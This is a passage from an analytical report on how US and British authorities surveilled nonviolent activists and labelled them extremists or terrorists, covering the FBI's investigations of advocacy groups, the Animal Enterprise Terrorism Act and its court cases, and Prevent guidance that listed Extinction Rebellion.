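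The last case concerned Glen Milner, whom a Seattle newspaper had described as a Quaker peace activist "under watch" for protesting at the city's Seafair festival in 2003. Fine found that the FBI had not investigated Milner improperly or broken its own policies. He also found no evidence that it had investigated Quakers as a group.

### How a case category put people on a watchlist

FBI agents filed some cases about nonviolent civil disobedience under the category "Acts of Terrorism". ProPublica's *Watchdog Faults FBI for Factually Weak Basis for Investigating Activists* reported that these included suspected trespass and vandalism. The subjects of these cases automatically went on a terrorist watchlist while the investigation lasted, even if they had not been charged with a crime. Greenpeace members were among those listed, according to The Washington Times (2010).

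The FBI's category was looser than the statutory definition of domestic terrorism. It covered people who pursued political or social goals partly through force or violence that broke federal law. A sit-in seems unlikely to fit even this looser definition.

Local police could check the watchlist during a traffic stop. The list had fewer than 10,000 terrorism-related entries in 2003, and its successor has hundreds of thousands, according to the ACLU's *Trapped in a Black Box*. People on such a list may face extra police attention without learning why. Michael German, a former FBI agent then working for the ACLU, told Inter Press Service that the listings had led to more spying and to travel delays (*U.S.: FBI Chastised for Spying on Activists*, 2010).

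### A mixed verdict

Fine did not find that the FBI had targeted any of the groups for investigation because of their First Amendment activities, meaning speech, protest and association that the Constitution protects. He did find that:

- the factual basis for some investigations was weak, and several showed little sign of a federal crime as opposed to a state one;
- the FBI extended some investigations without adequate grounds;
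- in a few instances it improperly kept information about the groups;
- it gave Congress and the public inaccurate information about the Pittsburgh leafleting.

Commentators drew very different conclusions from the report. Lawfare's *FBI Did Not Target Domestic Groups Based on 1st Amendment Activities* described it as exonerating the FBI on the main charge, while the Los Angeles Times' *FBI improperly investigated activists, Justice Department review finds* (2010) led with the improper investigations. The Catholic Herald overstated the findings when it reported that Fine had found "little or no basis" for the investigations in general, since his office's summary uses that phrase only about the Texas case.

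The emptywheel post argues that Fine missed a pattern by examining each incident separately. The Pittsburgh office put the Merton Center's antiwar work into terrorism files three times in about two years. Based on office logs, an agent who worked for the supervisor behind the leafleting assignment appeared to have written the unsigned memo of February 2003, though the agent denied it. Fine saw no sign that the two documents were connected.

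Fine's explanation that agents were filling time is believable because they admitted it. But it doesn't explain why they chose to watch pacifists. They may have assumed that terrorists were likely to be found near the antiwar movement, even if they had no wish to silence it. According to the Charity & Security Network, Fine also described some of the FBI's justifications as "speculative, after-the-fact rationalizations".

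### The FBI's reply and the rules since

DW's *Secret surveillance* (2010) reported that the FBI welcomed the main finding and said in a statement that it had not targeted any group for its speech. A spokesman told Inter Press Service that Fine had not called for "significant modifications" to its investigative powers. The FBI accepted all six of Fine's recommendations. One was that agents should record which federal law they suspect someone of breaking when they investigate advocacy groups over activities connected to protected speech. Such a record would have shown on the first day that the Texas case was weak. Fine also asked the FBI and the Justice Department for clearer guidance on when such cases belong under "Acts of Terrorism".

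Critics blamed the rules themselves. The ACLU's *Justice Department Report Finds FBI Spied on American Protestors* (2010) argued that the rules had permitted much of what Fine described. By then, they had become looser. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, new guidelines introduced "assessments", which agents can open without evidence of a crime, in December 2008, after the period Fine reviewed. Fine's recommendation about naming a federal law applied only to preliminary and full investigations, not to assessments.

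The FBI still uses assessments. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in *FBI Investigative Activities* (2026) that the FBI should strengthen its oversight of how agents open and conduct them. The Cato Institute, which published the restricted report, says it shows that the FBI used assessments on more than 1,000 individuals and groups, including religious and news organizations. Some of these assessments may have followed up real threats, so the total does not show how many were unjustified.

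### Effects on the groups

The FBI's files show that agents watched lawful political activity and recorded it as terrorism. The files are much less useful for judging whether anyone gave up protesting, because agents recorded who came to meetings and could not know who had stayed away.

Despite a blizzard, about 5,000 people joined the January 2003 march that the Merton Center's leaflets had advertised. The turnout doesn't show that the surveillance was harmless, because Tim Vining, who ran the center at the time, had no idea that the FBI was watching, and people cannot be frightened by surveillance they don't know about. Open contact is more likely to deter them. The ACLU's 2005 records request says that an FBI agent had visited one of the center's interns at home to ask about its activities. It is unknown whether the intern or anyone else left as a result.

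After the surveillance became public, activists gave different accounts of its effect. The Los Angeles Times reported that the Merton Center's president spoke of people being scared away. Alex Bradley and Marie Skoczylas of the Pittsburgh Organizing Group said they had always assumed someone was watching and had never let it change their goals or methods. Their account is credible, but long-standing members of an anarchist group are probably among the hardest people to frighten. A newcomer who didn't return after one meeting would probably not appear in the files or the newspapers.

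### Pennsylvania's bulletins on gas drilling opponents

Six days before Fine's report came out, Pennsylvania Governor Ed Rendell apologized for a similar episode. The state's Office of Homeland Security had paid a private organization, the Institute of Terrorism Research and Response, $125,000 for a year of reports. Bumsted and Conte (2010) report in *Ex-police devised ‘terror list’ in Pennsylvania* that a former police officer from York, Pennsylvania, and a former Jerusalem police captain ran the institute. The contract was part of a federal program to monitor threats to critical infrastructure, according to WHYY's *Activists say Pa. wasted money spying on them*.

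The office used the reports in an intelligence bulletin it sent out three times a week. One bulletin called opponents of gas drilling "environmental extremists", according to ProPublica's *Pa. Governor Apologizes for Tracking Enviro Extremists but Questions Remain*. Others listed a gay and lesbian festival, a candlelight vigil against the oil company BP, and a rally in support of Rendell's own education policy. "How in the Lord's name can we consider them to be terrorists?" Rendell asked, as quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Rendell appalled by state's tracking of activists* (2010).

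The Harrisburg Patriot-News, which uncovered the program, found that the state and its contractor had monitored more than protests. They had also tracked drilling opponents' web traffic and their attendance at township meetings, zoning meetings and screenings of the anti-drilling film *Gasland*. The bulletins also went to gas drilling interests, according to the Pike County Courier's *Governor orders end of terrorism contract* (2011). This is a more direct link to industry than anything in Fine's summary. A company could use these state-funded terrorism bulletins to learn which public meetings its critics were attending.

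Rendell's spokesman at first defended the bulletins, saying that including anti-drilling activity did not brand anyone who spoke publicly on the issue, as emptywheel's *When Political Activism Gets Treated as Potential Terrorism* (2010) noted. Rendell then canceled the contract, saying he had known nothing about it, but kept his homeland security director, James Powers. Powers resigned about two weeks later, according to a Jewish Telegraphic Agency story reproduced in the blog post *State of Pennsylvania contracted Israeli ‘security’ firm to collect data* (2010) by The 800 Pound Gorilla. Gilna's *Pennsylvania State Security Firm Drops Terrorist Tag for Environmental Activists* reported that the state later paid $40,000 to a group of anti-fracking activists.

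## The Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act in Congress and the courts

Being named in Pennsylvania's bulletins could embarrass people but could not send them to prison. The Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act (AETA) of 2006 put the word "terrorism" in the name of a federal crime that a person can commit by opening the cages at a mink farm. Critics say the law also frightens people who only want to hold a sign outside a fur shop.

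### The 1992 Act and the SHAC prosecution

AETA replaced the Animal Enterprise Protection Act of 1992, which made it a crime to use interstate commerce to physically disrupt a business or institution that used animals. According to notes to the current statute, the U.S. Code's *Force, violence, and threats involving animal enterprises*, the crime at first required more than $10,000 in economic damage, and the basic offense carried up to a year in prison. In 2002, Congress removed the threshold and introduced a scale of heavier penalties.

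The original section already used the label "animal enterprise terrorism", and Congress also ordered a study of how terrorism was affecting farms and laboratories that used animals. In 2006 Congress removed the word "terrorism" from the section's official heading and put it in the Act's popular name.

The best-known prosecution under the 1992 law was against Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty (SHAC), a campaign against Huntingdon Life Sciences. Huntingdon was the animal-testing company whose business links with Chiron had made Chiron a target in 2003. SHAC also pressured companies that dealt with Huntingdon. In Chicago, an organizer named Iver Robert Johnson III held weekly protests against such companies. These usually drew 10 to 20 people and were mostly lawful pickets.

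In May 2004 federal authorities arrested seven members of SHAC's American branch. Agres reported in The Scientist that the indictment accused them of a campaign to "terrorize" Huntingdon's officers and employees and the companies associated with it. Animal enterprise terrorism then carried up to three years in prison. Prosecutors also used the federal stalking law, since the 1992 Act addressed physical disruption and did not directly cover frightening people.

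The defendants became known as the SHAC 7. Capital & Main's *Fear for the First*, an article critical of the law, reports six convictions in March 2006 and sentences totaling 23 years. A federal judge in Massachusetts later wrote that seven defendants were convicted and received sentences between one and six years.

The Third Circuit upheld the defendants' convictions in *United States v. Fullmer* (2009), concluding that they had "coordinated and controlled" SHAC's illegal activities, which included intimidation, unlawful online disruption and threats such as one to burn down someone's house. Capital & Main describes their crime more narrowly, as posting information on a website about illegal acts by activists with no direct connection to SHAC. The First Amendment does not protect serious threats of violence, so on the court's findings the SHAC 7 were a poor example of people punished for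 speech. But the prosecution also alarmed activists who had only joined the pickets.

### How AETA passed

The SHAC convictions came eight months before AETA became law, so prosecutors could already win long sentences against an intimidation campaign. But they lacked a single offense that covered both threats and damage, and that protected a laboratory's suppliers and business partners as well as the laboratory.

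Capital & Main reports that biomedical and agricultural lobbyists joined the FBI in asking for "more effective tools". It calls the bill the "brainchild" of the American Legislative Exchange Council, a group in which companies and mostly conservative state legislators draft model laws. The Intercept (2015) also reported heavy lobbying by the agriculture and pharmaceutical industries. Both outlets opposed the law, but their accounts fit its text, which protects the people SHAC had targeted, namely anyone with "a connection to, relationship with, or transactions with" an animal business.

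Congress passed the bill with little delay. According to the legislative history printed with the U.S. Congress' *Public Law 109–374* (2006), the Senate passed it on September 29 and the House on November 13, and it became law two weeks later.

Supporters in Congress spoke mainly about violence. Representative James Sensenbrenner, a Wisconsin Republican, cited arson, acid poured on cars and razor blades sent through the mail. Representative Thomas Petri, also a Wisconsin Republican, listed animal releases alongside death threats and bombings. Senator Dianne Feinstein of California and Representative Bobby Scott of Virginia, both Democrats, said the bill would not affect peaceful protest, and Scott said Congress had added wording to reassure doubters. Courts later gave those assurances considerable weight.

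### What the law covers

AETA is section 43 of title 18 of the U.S. Code. A completed offense has three elements:

- **A link to interstate commerce.** The person crosses a state or national border, or uses the mail or another "facility" of interstate commerce, such as the telephone network.
- **A purpose.** The person means to damage or interfere with the operations of an animal enterprise. The term covers any commercial or academic enterprise that uses or sells animals or animal products, as well as zoos, shelters, pet stores, circuses, rodeos and agricultural fairs.
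- **A harmful act connected with that purpose.** The person either intentionally damages or causes the loss of property, or intentionally puts someone in reasonable fear of death or serious injury.

The property may belong to the animal enterprise or to anyone who does business with it. The threat offense requires a "course of conduct" involving threats, vandalism, property damage, trespass, harassment or intimidation. A course of conduct means at least two acts with a continuing purpose. The target's fear can be for their own safety or that of a close relative or partner.

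The Act also punishes anyone who "conspires or attempts to do so", and activists have argued that "do so" is dangerously unclear. If "so" refers to the purpose, two people who merely plan to interfere with a fur shop's business could be guilty of conspiracy. Every court to rule on this has read "so" as referring to the property damage or the threats. The judges noted that otherwise anyone who had the forbidden purpose and used a telephone would already be guilty of an attempt, and most of the section would be pointless.

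The penalties depend on injury, fear and money.

| Maximum prison term | When it applies |
|---|---|
| 1 year | Economic damage of $10,000 or less, with nobody put in reasonable fear of death or serious injury |
| 5 years | Damage above $10,000 and up to $100,000, or reasonable fear of death or serious injury, with nobody hurt |
| 10 years | Damage above $100,000, or substantial bodily injury |
| 20 years | Damage above $1 million, or serious bodily injury |
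| Life | A death |

The scale therefore treats a loss of more than $1 million like a disfiguring injury. "Economic damage" includes lost profits, extra costs such as security, and the expense of repeating a ruined experiment. It excludes "lawful economic disruption (including a lawful boycott)" that results from public reaction to information about an animal enterprise. If activists burgle a laboratory and also publish evidence of cruelty there, the business it loses because of that evidence should not add to their sentence.

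Under a separate clause, the section does not prohibit expressive conduct protected by the First Amendment, including peaceful picketing. Critics consider this clause nearly worthless because the Constitution would override the statute anyway, but courts have relied on it to choose the narrower meaning of unclear words elsewhere in the Act.

### A boycott, a picket, an investigation and a mink release

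Boycott organizers want to interfere with a company's business and almost certainly use the internet to do it, but they commit no offense under the Act because they damage no property and threaten nobody. Activists feared that "personal property" might include profits. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit rejected that reading in *USA v. Kevin Johnson* (2017), holding that a defendant must damage something tangible, such as animals or records, and that lost profits affect only the penalty.

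Picketing a researcher's home is a harder case. A quiet picket that follows local rules is lawful. Without property damage, picketing becomes an AETA crime only if the picketers intentionally make someone fear death or serious injury, or attempt or conspire to do so. People who return several times at night in masks and pound on the door might meet that test without making an explicit threat, while people who chant from the sidewalk in daylight should not. In cases between these two, the outcome would depend on details such as what people shouted and how close they came to the house.

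An undercover investigator who takes a job at a farm and films the animals does not violate AETA, even if the video ruins the farm's business. Some states have separate "ag-gag" laws against this kind of whistleblowing. An investigator who leaves with a sick hen does violate AETA, because animals count as property under the Act and taking one causes a loss. Activists who take animals publicly, without hiding their identities, call it open rescue.

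A mink release violates the Act if the activists crossed a state line or used a telephone to arrange it, because the farmer loses the animals that escape. The activists may also damage fences and records. The federal definition of domestic terrorism covers only acts dangerous to human life, so a release that endangers no one's life can be a crime under the Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act without being domestic terrorism.

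Just Security's *Is Throwing a Rock Through a Window “Terrorism”?* reports that a federal prosecutor admitted in court that throwing a rock through the window of a Whole Foods, a supermarket that sells meat, could violate AETA. The thrower would have to intend to interfere with the store's business, and the maximum sentence would be a year in prison if the damage were less than $10,000. This is a better criticism of the law than the claim that it bans boycotts, because the government agreed with the critics about what the law covers.

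### United States v. Buddenberg

In the first AETA prosecution, a grand jury indicted Joseph Buddenberg, Maryam Khajavi, Nathan Pope and Adriana Stumpo in March 2009 over demonstrations at the homes of biomedical researchers from the University of California's Berkeley and Santa Cruz campuses. An FBI terrorism task force had arrested them. The government called the demonstrations threatening. The Center for Constitutional Rights (CCR), a legal advocacy group that helped defend the four, described their conduct as protesting, chanting, leafleting, writing on the sidewalk in chalk and looking up researchers online.

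The defendants first argued that the Act was unconstitutional as written. Judge Ronald Whyte disagreed in October 2009, in a ruling that Georgetown Law (2009) reprinted. He said the defendants had offered no example of protected speech that would violate the threat provision. A lawful picketer doesn't intentionally make people fear for their lives, and someone who does has usually made a threat that the First Amendment does not protect.

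The defendants then challenged the indictment. One count covered ten months and fifteen counties, and mostly repeated the words of the statute. It did not name a researcher, describe a threat or specify what any of the four had done. The conspiracy count was slightly more specific, giving the dates of two sets of home demonstrations and alleging that Pope, Stumpo and another person had searched the internet for information about Santa Cruz researchers.

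Prosecutors answered that they had supplied the missing details by giving the defense a list of eight incidents and more than 3,000 pages of documents, including police reports. Whyte, of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, ruled in his *Order Dismissing Indictment Without Prejudice and Denying as Moot Other Pending Motions* (2010) that this was not enough, because a grand jury has to approve the facts behind a serious federal charge. If prosecutors could fill in the facts afterwards, a jury might convict the four defendants of something the grand jury had never considered.

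Whyte thought the details were especially important because the alleged behavior could fall anywhere on "a wide spectrum from criminal conduct to constitutionally protected political protest". The government had said that for some incidents it would rely on the defendants' conduct as a whole rather than on any single act. Whyte replied that this showed the problem with the indictment.

The dismissal left prosecutors free to seek a better indictment, and Whyte called the alleged offenses serious enough to justify further proceedings. CCR's *Judge Dismisses Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act Indictments Against Activists* (2010) called the dismissal a "huge victory" for the First Amendment, but Whyte had not decided whether the First Amendment protected the protests. The ruling came sixteen months after the indictment, and according to Truthout, each of the four defendants had faced up to ten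 years in prison. Activists deciding whether to join a picket may have given more weight to the arrests than to the eventual dismissal.

### What the Blum plaintiffs gave up

In December 2011 CCR sued the government on behalf of five activists who had not been charged under AETA. The five said that fear of prosecution as terrorists had made them limit or stop lawful advocacy, according to a press release published by Common Dreams (2011). *Blum et al v. Holder* (2013), from the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts, gives the fullest account of their claims. That account comes from their complaint, which the judge had to accept as true at that stage, so nobody questioned them under oath.

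Sarahjane Blum had spent years exposing the foie gras industry. She wanted to document a farm in Minnesota with the owner's permission and from public land, then organize protests and letter-writing against restaurants that served foie gras. She also declined to show her documentary at a 2010 conference in Seattle. She reasoned that if the film persuaded people to stop buying foie gras, farms would lose profits and prosecutors might treat the loss as damage to property.

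Ryan Shapiro, who had worked with Blum on the foie gras campaign, stopped filming conditions on farms, although he considered filming the most effective thing he could do. He kept handing out leaflets and speaking in public, and began a doctorate on how governments come to treat animal advocates as security threats.

Lauren Gazzola, one of the SHAC defendants, was sentenced to 52 months. At a law school in 2011, she told the audience that she would do it all again. She had wanted to add, "So go do it," but left that out in case prosecutors used it as evidence of a conspiracy.

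Lana Lehr was the least likely of the five to attract the FBI's attention. She ran a charity for pet rabbits, had never been arrested, and had attended only lawful protests with permits. But she was a licensed psychotherapist, and each year when she renewed her license she was asked whether she had been arrested. She had not attended an animal rights protest since 2009, and she had stopped giving out literature at events for rabbit breeders and bringing rabbits to restaurants that served rabbit.

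The fifth plaintiff was Iver Robert Johnson, the Chicago organizer. His regional SHAC demonstrations had once drawn 100 to 200 people. At a Chicago protest in 2007, he found more than 40 police officers in riot gear and no other protesters. He spent about six months organizing more protests, which drew four or five people each. Activists told him they were too afraid of terrorism charges to come.

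Johnson's account comes closest to measuring a chilling effect, because it compares turnout before and after and gives the absent activists' own reasons. But SHAC had just lost its national leaders to prison, which would have weakened the campaign even without AETA. Blum and Shapiro also dated their retreat to the SHAC convictions, which came under the older law. Blum gave other reasons, including caring for her mother and depression over her friends' imprisonment. The SHAC prosecution probably frightened people at least as much as the new statute did.

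Some of the activism the law discouraged was already illegal. Police arrested Blum and Shapiro in 2004 for taking part in an open rescue at a foie gras farm. Shapiro pleaded guilty to misdemeanor trespass and received community service. He worried that the same act might now bring a terrorism charge, and he was probably right, since taking ducks from a farm causes a loss of property. Discouraging such acts is a normal aim of criminal law, though one can still object to the severity of the penalty.

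### Why the courts turned them away

Judge Joseph Tauro dismissed the suit in March 2013, though he did not doubt that the plaintiffs' fear was sincere. To sue in federal court, a person needs standing, which requires an actual or imminent injury. Giving up speech can count as an injury, but only if the fear behind it is "objectively reasonable". Tauro compared each plaintiff's plans with the statute and found that none involved damaging property or making anyone fear death, so he concluded their fear was unreasonable.

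A year later, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit upheld the dismissal in *Blum v. Holder* (2014). It relied partly on *Clapper v. Amnesty International*, a 2013 decision in which the Supreme Court ruled that lawyers and journalists who feared the government would intercept their calls with people abroad lacked standing to sue. The Court held that a future injury must be "certainly impending", and that people cannot create standing by taking costly precautions against something that might never happen. The First Circuit thought this test might be stricter than its own earlier one, but said the *Blum* plaintiffs would lose under either.

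The government's lawyers told the appeals judges that there was "no intent to prosecute" the plaintiffs for what they called "essentially peaceful protest", and that no prosecutor would charge people with having "conspired to have a purpose". The judges gave these assurances particular weight. They also noted that AETA prosecutions were rare and had involved quite different conduct.

The plaintiffs' lawyers at the Center for Constitutional Rights (CCR) thought the court had avoided the real question. In *Update on CCR's Animal Enterprise Terrorism Case*, CCR argued that the law plainly covers causing a business to lose money, whether by arson or by handing out a flier, and that Congress cannot save such a law just by adding a sentence that denies it restricts protected speech. CCR also pointed out that courts had long let people challenge criminal laws before being charged, including doctors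 who opposed abortion bans and teachers who opposed bans on teaching evolution.

CCR's reading of the statute is weak. "Personal property" appears next to "animals or records" and must be "used by" an animal enterprise, wording that doesn't naturally describe future profits. CCR's complaint about standing is stronger. Activists who plan only lawful acts cannot challenge the law because courts will say it doesn't cover them, while those who plan to free mink can't argue that it is vague because it clearly does cover them. Gazzola told Capital & Main that, unless she was already facing prison, "I cannot even get my foot in the courtroom door."

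Some such rule makes sense because, without it, anyone could challenge almost any criminal law by giving it an extreme interpretation and claiming to fear prosecution. Although the plaintiffs lost, they obtained a public promise from the government and an opinion that future defendants could quote. The promise covered only what these five people said they wanted to do, and another administration could take a different view, but a prosecutor who charged someone for leafleting would now have to explain away the government's earlier statements.

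The New York City Bar Association, in its *Amicus Brief* (2013) supporting the plaintiffs, argued that the word "terrorism" discourages speech. The brief overstated what the law covers by listing leafleting and boycotts, but its point about the name does not depend on that error. Most people will know only what the statute is called, even if a court explains what it means. The First Circuit decided whether the plaintiffs' fear was legally reasonable, not how many people were afraid.

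### United States v. Johnson

Kevin Johnson and Tyler Lang could challenge the law because prosecutors had charged them under it. In August 2013 the two men traveled from Los Angeles to a mink farm in Morris, Illinois. They released about 2,000 mink, took down parts of the fence and destroyed the cards that recorded each animal's breed. They also poured a caustic substance on two vehicles and painted "Liberation is Love" on a barn. The damage was between $120,000 and $200,000. The farmers recovered 1,600 mink, and the rest died or disappeared, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

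Police caught Johnson and Lang on their way to a fox farm, and an Illinois court convicted both of possessing burglary tools. Johnson received 30 months in prison, while Lang received a conditional discharge, a sentence without prison. Federal prosecutors charged them under the AETA in July 2014. Both men pleaded guilty to conspiracy but kept the right to appeal on constitutional grounds. Johnson's federal sentence was three years, and Lang's included six months of home confinement.

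In the first of three arguments on appeal, the defendants said that AETA covered protected speech, and the Seventh Circuit answered by limiting the Act to tangible property, as described above. They then argued that the law was so broad that it invited unfair enforcement, because it could apply to a crime against almost any restaurant or grocery store, yet the government had used it only against animal rights activists. Their main example was a group of California teenagers who had broken into a shed and killed more than 900 chickens with a golf club and other weapons, but were not charged under AETA.

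The judges found the comparison unconvincing. As far as they could tell from a newspaper article, the teenagers had not crossed a state line and had no purpose at all. If activists were charged most often, the judges reasoned, that might be because they broke this law most often. That is a fair answer about individual cases, but it overlooks that Congress wrote the statute to require a purpose of interfering with animal businesses, so it will apply mostly to people who oppose those businesses.

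CCR's *“Terrorism” Law Targeting Animal Rights Activists is Unconstitutional, Attorneys Argue in Court* (2016) set out the last argument, that punishing nonviolent acts as "terrorism" denies due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair treatment by the law. The defendants compared themselves to people in New York who had kidnapped a child without committing sexual assault but still had to register as sex offenders.

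The Seventh Circuit saw little resemblance, because nobody had to register as a terrorist under AETA and neither man had received a longer sentence for committing a terrorist act. The only practical effect the judges identified was that a government counterterrorism employee would review where each man served his sentence. The defendants could not name anyone who had gone to one of the most restrictive federal prison units for a nonviolent property crime under the Act, though Capital & Main had warned that people convicted under it could end up there.

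The court then asked whether Congress had any rational basis for using the word "terrorism", which is a very easy test for the government to pass. Lawmakers had worried about bombings and arson, so the court found that the name was not "utterly unreasonable", even if it "may not describe every act criminalized by the statute". The judges upheld the law in November 2017 without having to decide whether releasing mink is terrorism.

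Their list of consequences did not include damage to reputation. Courthouse News began its report on the decision by saying the court had upheld Johnson's prosecution "as a terrorist". An employer or landlord who searched for Johnson's name could easily find that phrase.

### Whether a rarely used law can chill speech

Prosecutors have seldom used AETA. By the time of *Blum*, the plaintiffs could cite the Buddenberg case and two other prosecutions, both over releases of farm animals and related vandalism. In one of these, in Utah, two men pleaded guilty after 500 animals escaped in a raid on a mink farm. The case against Johnson and Lang followed in 2014. In July 2015 a federal grand jury in San Diego indicted Joseph Buddenberg again, this time with Nicole Kissane. The indictment, *United States of America v. Joseph Buddenberg* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2015), charged them with conspiring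 to violate AETA and cited the penalty for more than $100,000 in damage.

That makes at least five prosecutions in the law's first nine years. The total may be higher, since cases that end in a quick guilty plea attract little notice, and there may have been others since 2015. Even so, it is far below the FBI's earlier count of about 83 eco-terrorist incidents a year. The crimes may have become rarer, or investigators may have failed to solve them. Prosecutors could also use other laws, including those on arson, burglary and stalking.

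Local prosecutors can readily charge activists without AETA. In March 2026, activists broke into Ridglan Farms, a beagle breeder in Wisconsin, in what they called an open rescue. The Dane County district attorney charged 47 people in July, as Polcyn and Mandella (2026) reported in *Prosecutors charge 47 people in March 'open rescue' of Ridglan Farms beagles*. The defendants first appeared before a county judge on October 19 (Polcyn, 2026, *Ridglan Farms beagles*). A breeder is an animal enterprise and a dog is property, so AETA would probably cover anyone who crossed a state line to take one. The federal government could still bring charges, as it did against Johnson and Lang eleven months after their arrest.

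The break-in also suggests that AETA does not deter everyone, since dozens of people openly committed a property crime nearly twenty years after Congress called such crimes terrorism. But people who break into a breeding facility to take dogs have already accepted the risk of arrest, so their behavior is a poor guide to what more cautious supporters will do.

A rarely enforced law can still have a chilling effect, because people respond to the risk they perceive, and a single widely reported case can shape that perception. Opponents of the law may have added to the fear. An activist who read CCR's warning that AETA could be used to prosecute handing out fliers as terrorism would have had more reason to stay home than one who read the government's promise in *Blum*. The warning was probably also easier to find, since it was on CCR's website and the promise was in a long court opinion.

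Lehr's case is the most persuasive, because she stopped doing things that were plainly legal and had no record that might have made her a suspect. She also had a specific reason to fear an arrest, even one that did not lead to a conviction. She last attended a protest in the year prosecutors indicted the Buddenberg four, though her complaint did not say that their case was the reason she stopped. The courts dismissed the lawsuit before anyone could gather evidence of how many other people had made the same choice.

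## Extinction Rebellion in British counter-terrorism guidance

In November 2019, a regional police unit in Britain produced a guide that treated Extinction Rebellion, a nonviolent climate protest group, as one of the ideologies that might justify a referral to Prevent. Prevent is the government program for people thought at risk of being drawn into terrorism. A teacher, doctor or employer can refer someone to it, so people can come to the attention of counter-terrorism police without being arrested.

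### How Prevent and Channel work

Tony Blair's government set up Prevent in 2003. Anyone can refer a person they are worried about, usually by filling in a form explaining why. Since 2015, public bodies, including councils, prisons, the police, hospitals and places of education, have been under a legal duty to take the risk of radicalization into account, according to BBC's *Prevent*. The duty doesn't require them to report every suspicion, but newspapers often describe it as a duty to report, and a cautious teacher might well treat it as one.

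The police then decide whether the person may need more than a first assessment. If so, the case goes to Channel, where a panel from the local authority, the police and other agencies can offer what Stockton-on-Tees Borough Council's *Safeguarding Young People from Radicalisation and Extremism* calls "a tailored package of support". Taking part is voluntary. The Guardian's *Environment and animal rights activists being referred to Prevent programme* (2020) reported that Prevent received 5,738 referrals in the year to March 2019 and that only about one in ten advanced to Channel.

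A referral gives the police the name of someone who may have done nothing illegal, even though it is not a criminal charge and officials may close the case within days.

Prevent deals mainly with Islamist and far-right terrorism, but its definition of extremism is much wider. Procedures Online's *Radicalisation and Violent Extremism* notes that the government's 2011 strategy defined extremism as "vocal or active opposition to fundamental British values", which include democracy and the rule of law. A loose reading of this definition could cover a group that openly breaks the law and says Parliament has failed. But David Knowles, a former national lead for Prevent in education who had a significant role in introducing the 2015 duty, told the BBC that people who glue themselves to a road are not extremists, because breaking the law in a protest doesn't mean opposing the rule of law.

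### Policy Exchange's case against Extinction Rebellion

Extinction Rebellion launched in October 2018 with a "Declaration of Rebellion" in Parliament Square. It wanted the government to declare a climate emergency, cut net carbon emissions to zero by 2025, and follow the decisions of a citizens' assembly, a panel of ordinary people chosen by lot. In April 2019 its supporters blocked roads and bridges in central London for more than a week. The police made about 1,200 arrests and spent an estimated £16 million.

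That July, Policy Exchange, a think tank with close ties to the Conservative government of the time, published *Extremism Rebellion*, a report on the group by Wilson and Walton. Richard Walton had run the Metropolitan Police's Counter Terrorism Command until 2016. Wilson and Walton accepted that many supporters were sincerely worried about the climate, and they did not dispute climate science. But they argued that the group's leaders also aimed to use mass law-breaking to bring down the existing democratic and economic system, that this aim was rooted in anarchism and anti-capitalism, and that many followers were "completely unaware" of it. In his preface, Walton went further, arguing that anyone who accepts planned mass law-breaking for a political cause in a democracy has become an extremist.

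The report made six recommendations:

- The police should do more to stop illegal protest tactics before they cause disruption.
- Protest law needed urgent reform to give the police more power to restrict planned protests and deal with tactics such as blocking roads.
- Prosecutors should charge everyone who breaks the law at a protest.
- Politicians and public figures should not endorse or meet Extinction Rebellion.
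- The Commission for Countering Extremism, a government advisory body, should make sure that national strategy covered far-left, anarchist and environmentalist extremism.
- The Home Office, the interior ministry, should add up the cost of the group's unlawful protests.

None of the six mentioned Prevent.

The best evidence for the report's main claim came from Roger Hallam, one of the group's founders, who had told an audience that if governments did not act, "we will bring them down and create a democracy fit for purpose", and that some people might die in the process. The citizens' assembly was weaker evidence of hostility to democracy, because Wilson and Walton themselves recorded that in June 2019 six committees of MPs had announced plans for one.

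The report said little about violence. It acknowledged that the group was committed to nonviolence, but noted that its leaders had considered flying drones at Heathrow Airport to stop flights, which might have endangered the public and amounted to a terrorism offense. It concluded from this and the leaders' extreme aims that violence by some people on the fringes was "not inconceivable," but the same could be said of almost any large movement.

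Within a week, two academics, Mair and Steinberger (2019), replied with *In the Age of Extinction, Who is Extreme?*, which called the warning about violence pure speculation. They also pointed out that Emmeline Pankhurst and Martin Luther King Jr. had defended breaking the law, so a definition that made Extinction Rebellion extremist would also cover the suffragettes and the civil rights movement. That is a strong objection to Walton's preface. But they overstated their case by saying the report had smeared the group as terrorists, since its usual word was "extremist". They also spent much of their reply defending the view that economic growth makes environmental targets harder to meet, which, even if true, doesn't settle whether Hallam wanted to overthrow a government.

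They suspected that Policy Exchange, which does not name its donors, was protecting particular industries. Three years later, openDemocracy's *Revealed* (2022) found that the oil company ExxonMobil had given $30,000 to the think tank's American fundraising arm in 2017. ExxonMobil recorded the donation as being for "energy and environment". But it was well under 1 percent of the almost $5 million the fundraising arm had received since 2012, and openDemocracy did not report that ExxonMobil had asked for the study or paid for it. The donation shows that an oil company considered Policy Exchange worth supporting, but it is poor evidence that the company was behind the extremism label.

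### The guide for teachers and police

Counter Terrorism Policing South East is the regional unit for Hampshire, Kent, Surrey, Sussex and the Thames Valley. Its 12-page guide, *Safeguarding young people and adults from ideological extremism*, was for police officers, government organizations and teachers, and addressed anyone in "regular, direct contact with young people or members of the public". It listed warning signs and advised readers to consider a Prevent referral if they thought someone was falling under the influence of extremists.

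Extinction Rebellion had a whole page in the guide. The guide also listed National Action, a neo-Nazi group, and al-Muhajiroun, an Islamist group whose followers had committed murders in Britain. The government had proscribed both as terrorist organizations. *Extinction Rebellion is an extremist group* (Spiked, 2020) reports that the guide also covered Generation Identity, a far-right group. *We should be outraged that the police listed Extinction Rebellion as extremists* (Apple, 2020) reports that it included "extreme satanism".

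The Guardian's *Terrorism police list Extinction Rebellion as extremist ideology* (2020) quoted the environmental warning signs at length. Readers were to look out for people who:

- spoke in "strong or emotive terms" about subjects such as climate change, species extinction, fracking or airport expansion;
- neglected to attend school or joined "planned school walkouts", an apparent reference to the school climate strikes inspired by the Swedish activist Greta Thunberg;
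- took part in sit-down protests, hung banners or wrote "environmentally themed graffiti".

Another page dealt with animal rights extremism. Polden (2020) reported in *Are you a potential terrorist?* that the signs listed there included giving up meat, strongly opposing zoos or fox hunting, and questioning other people's choice of products tested on animals.

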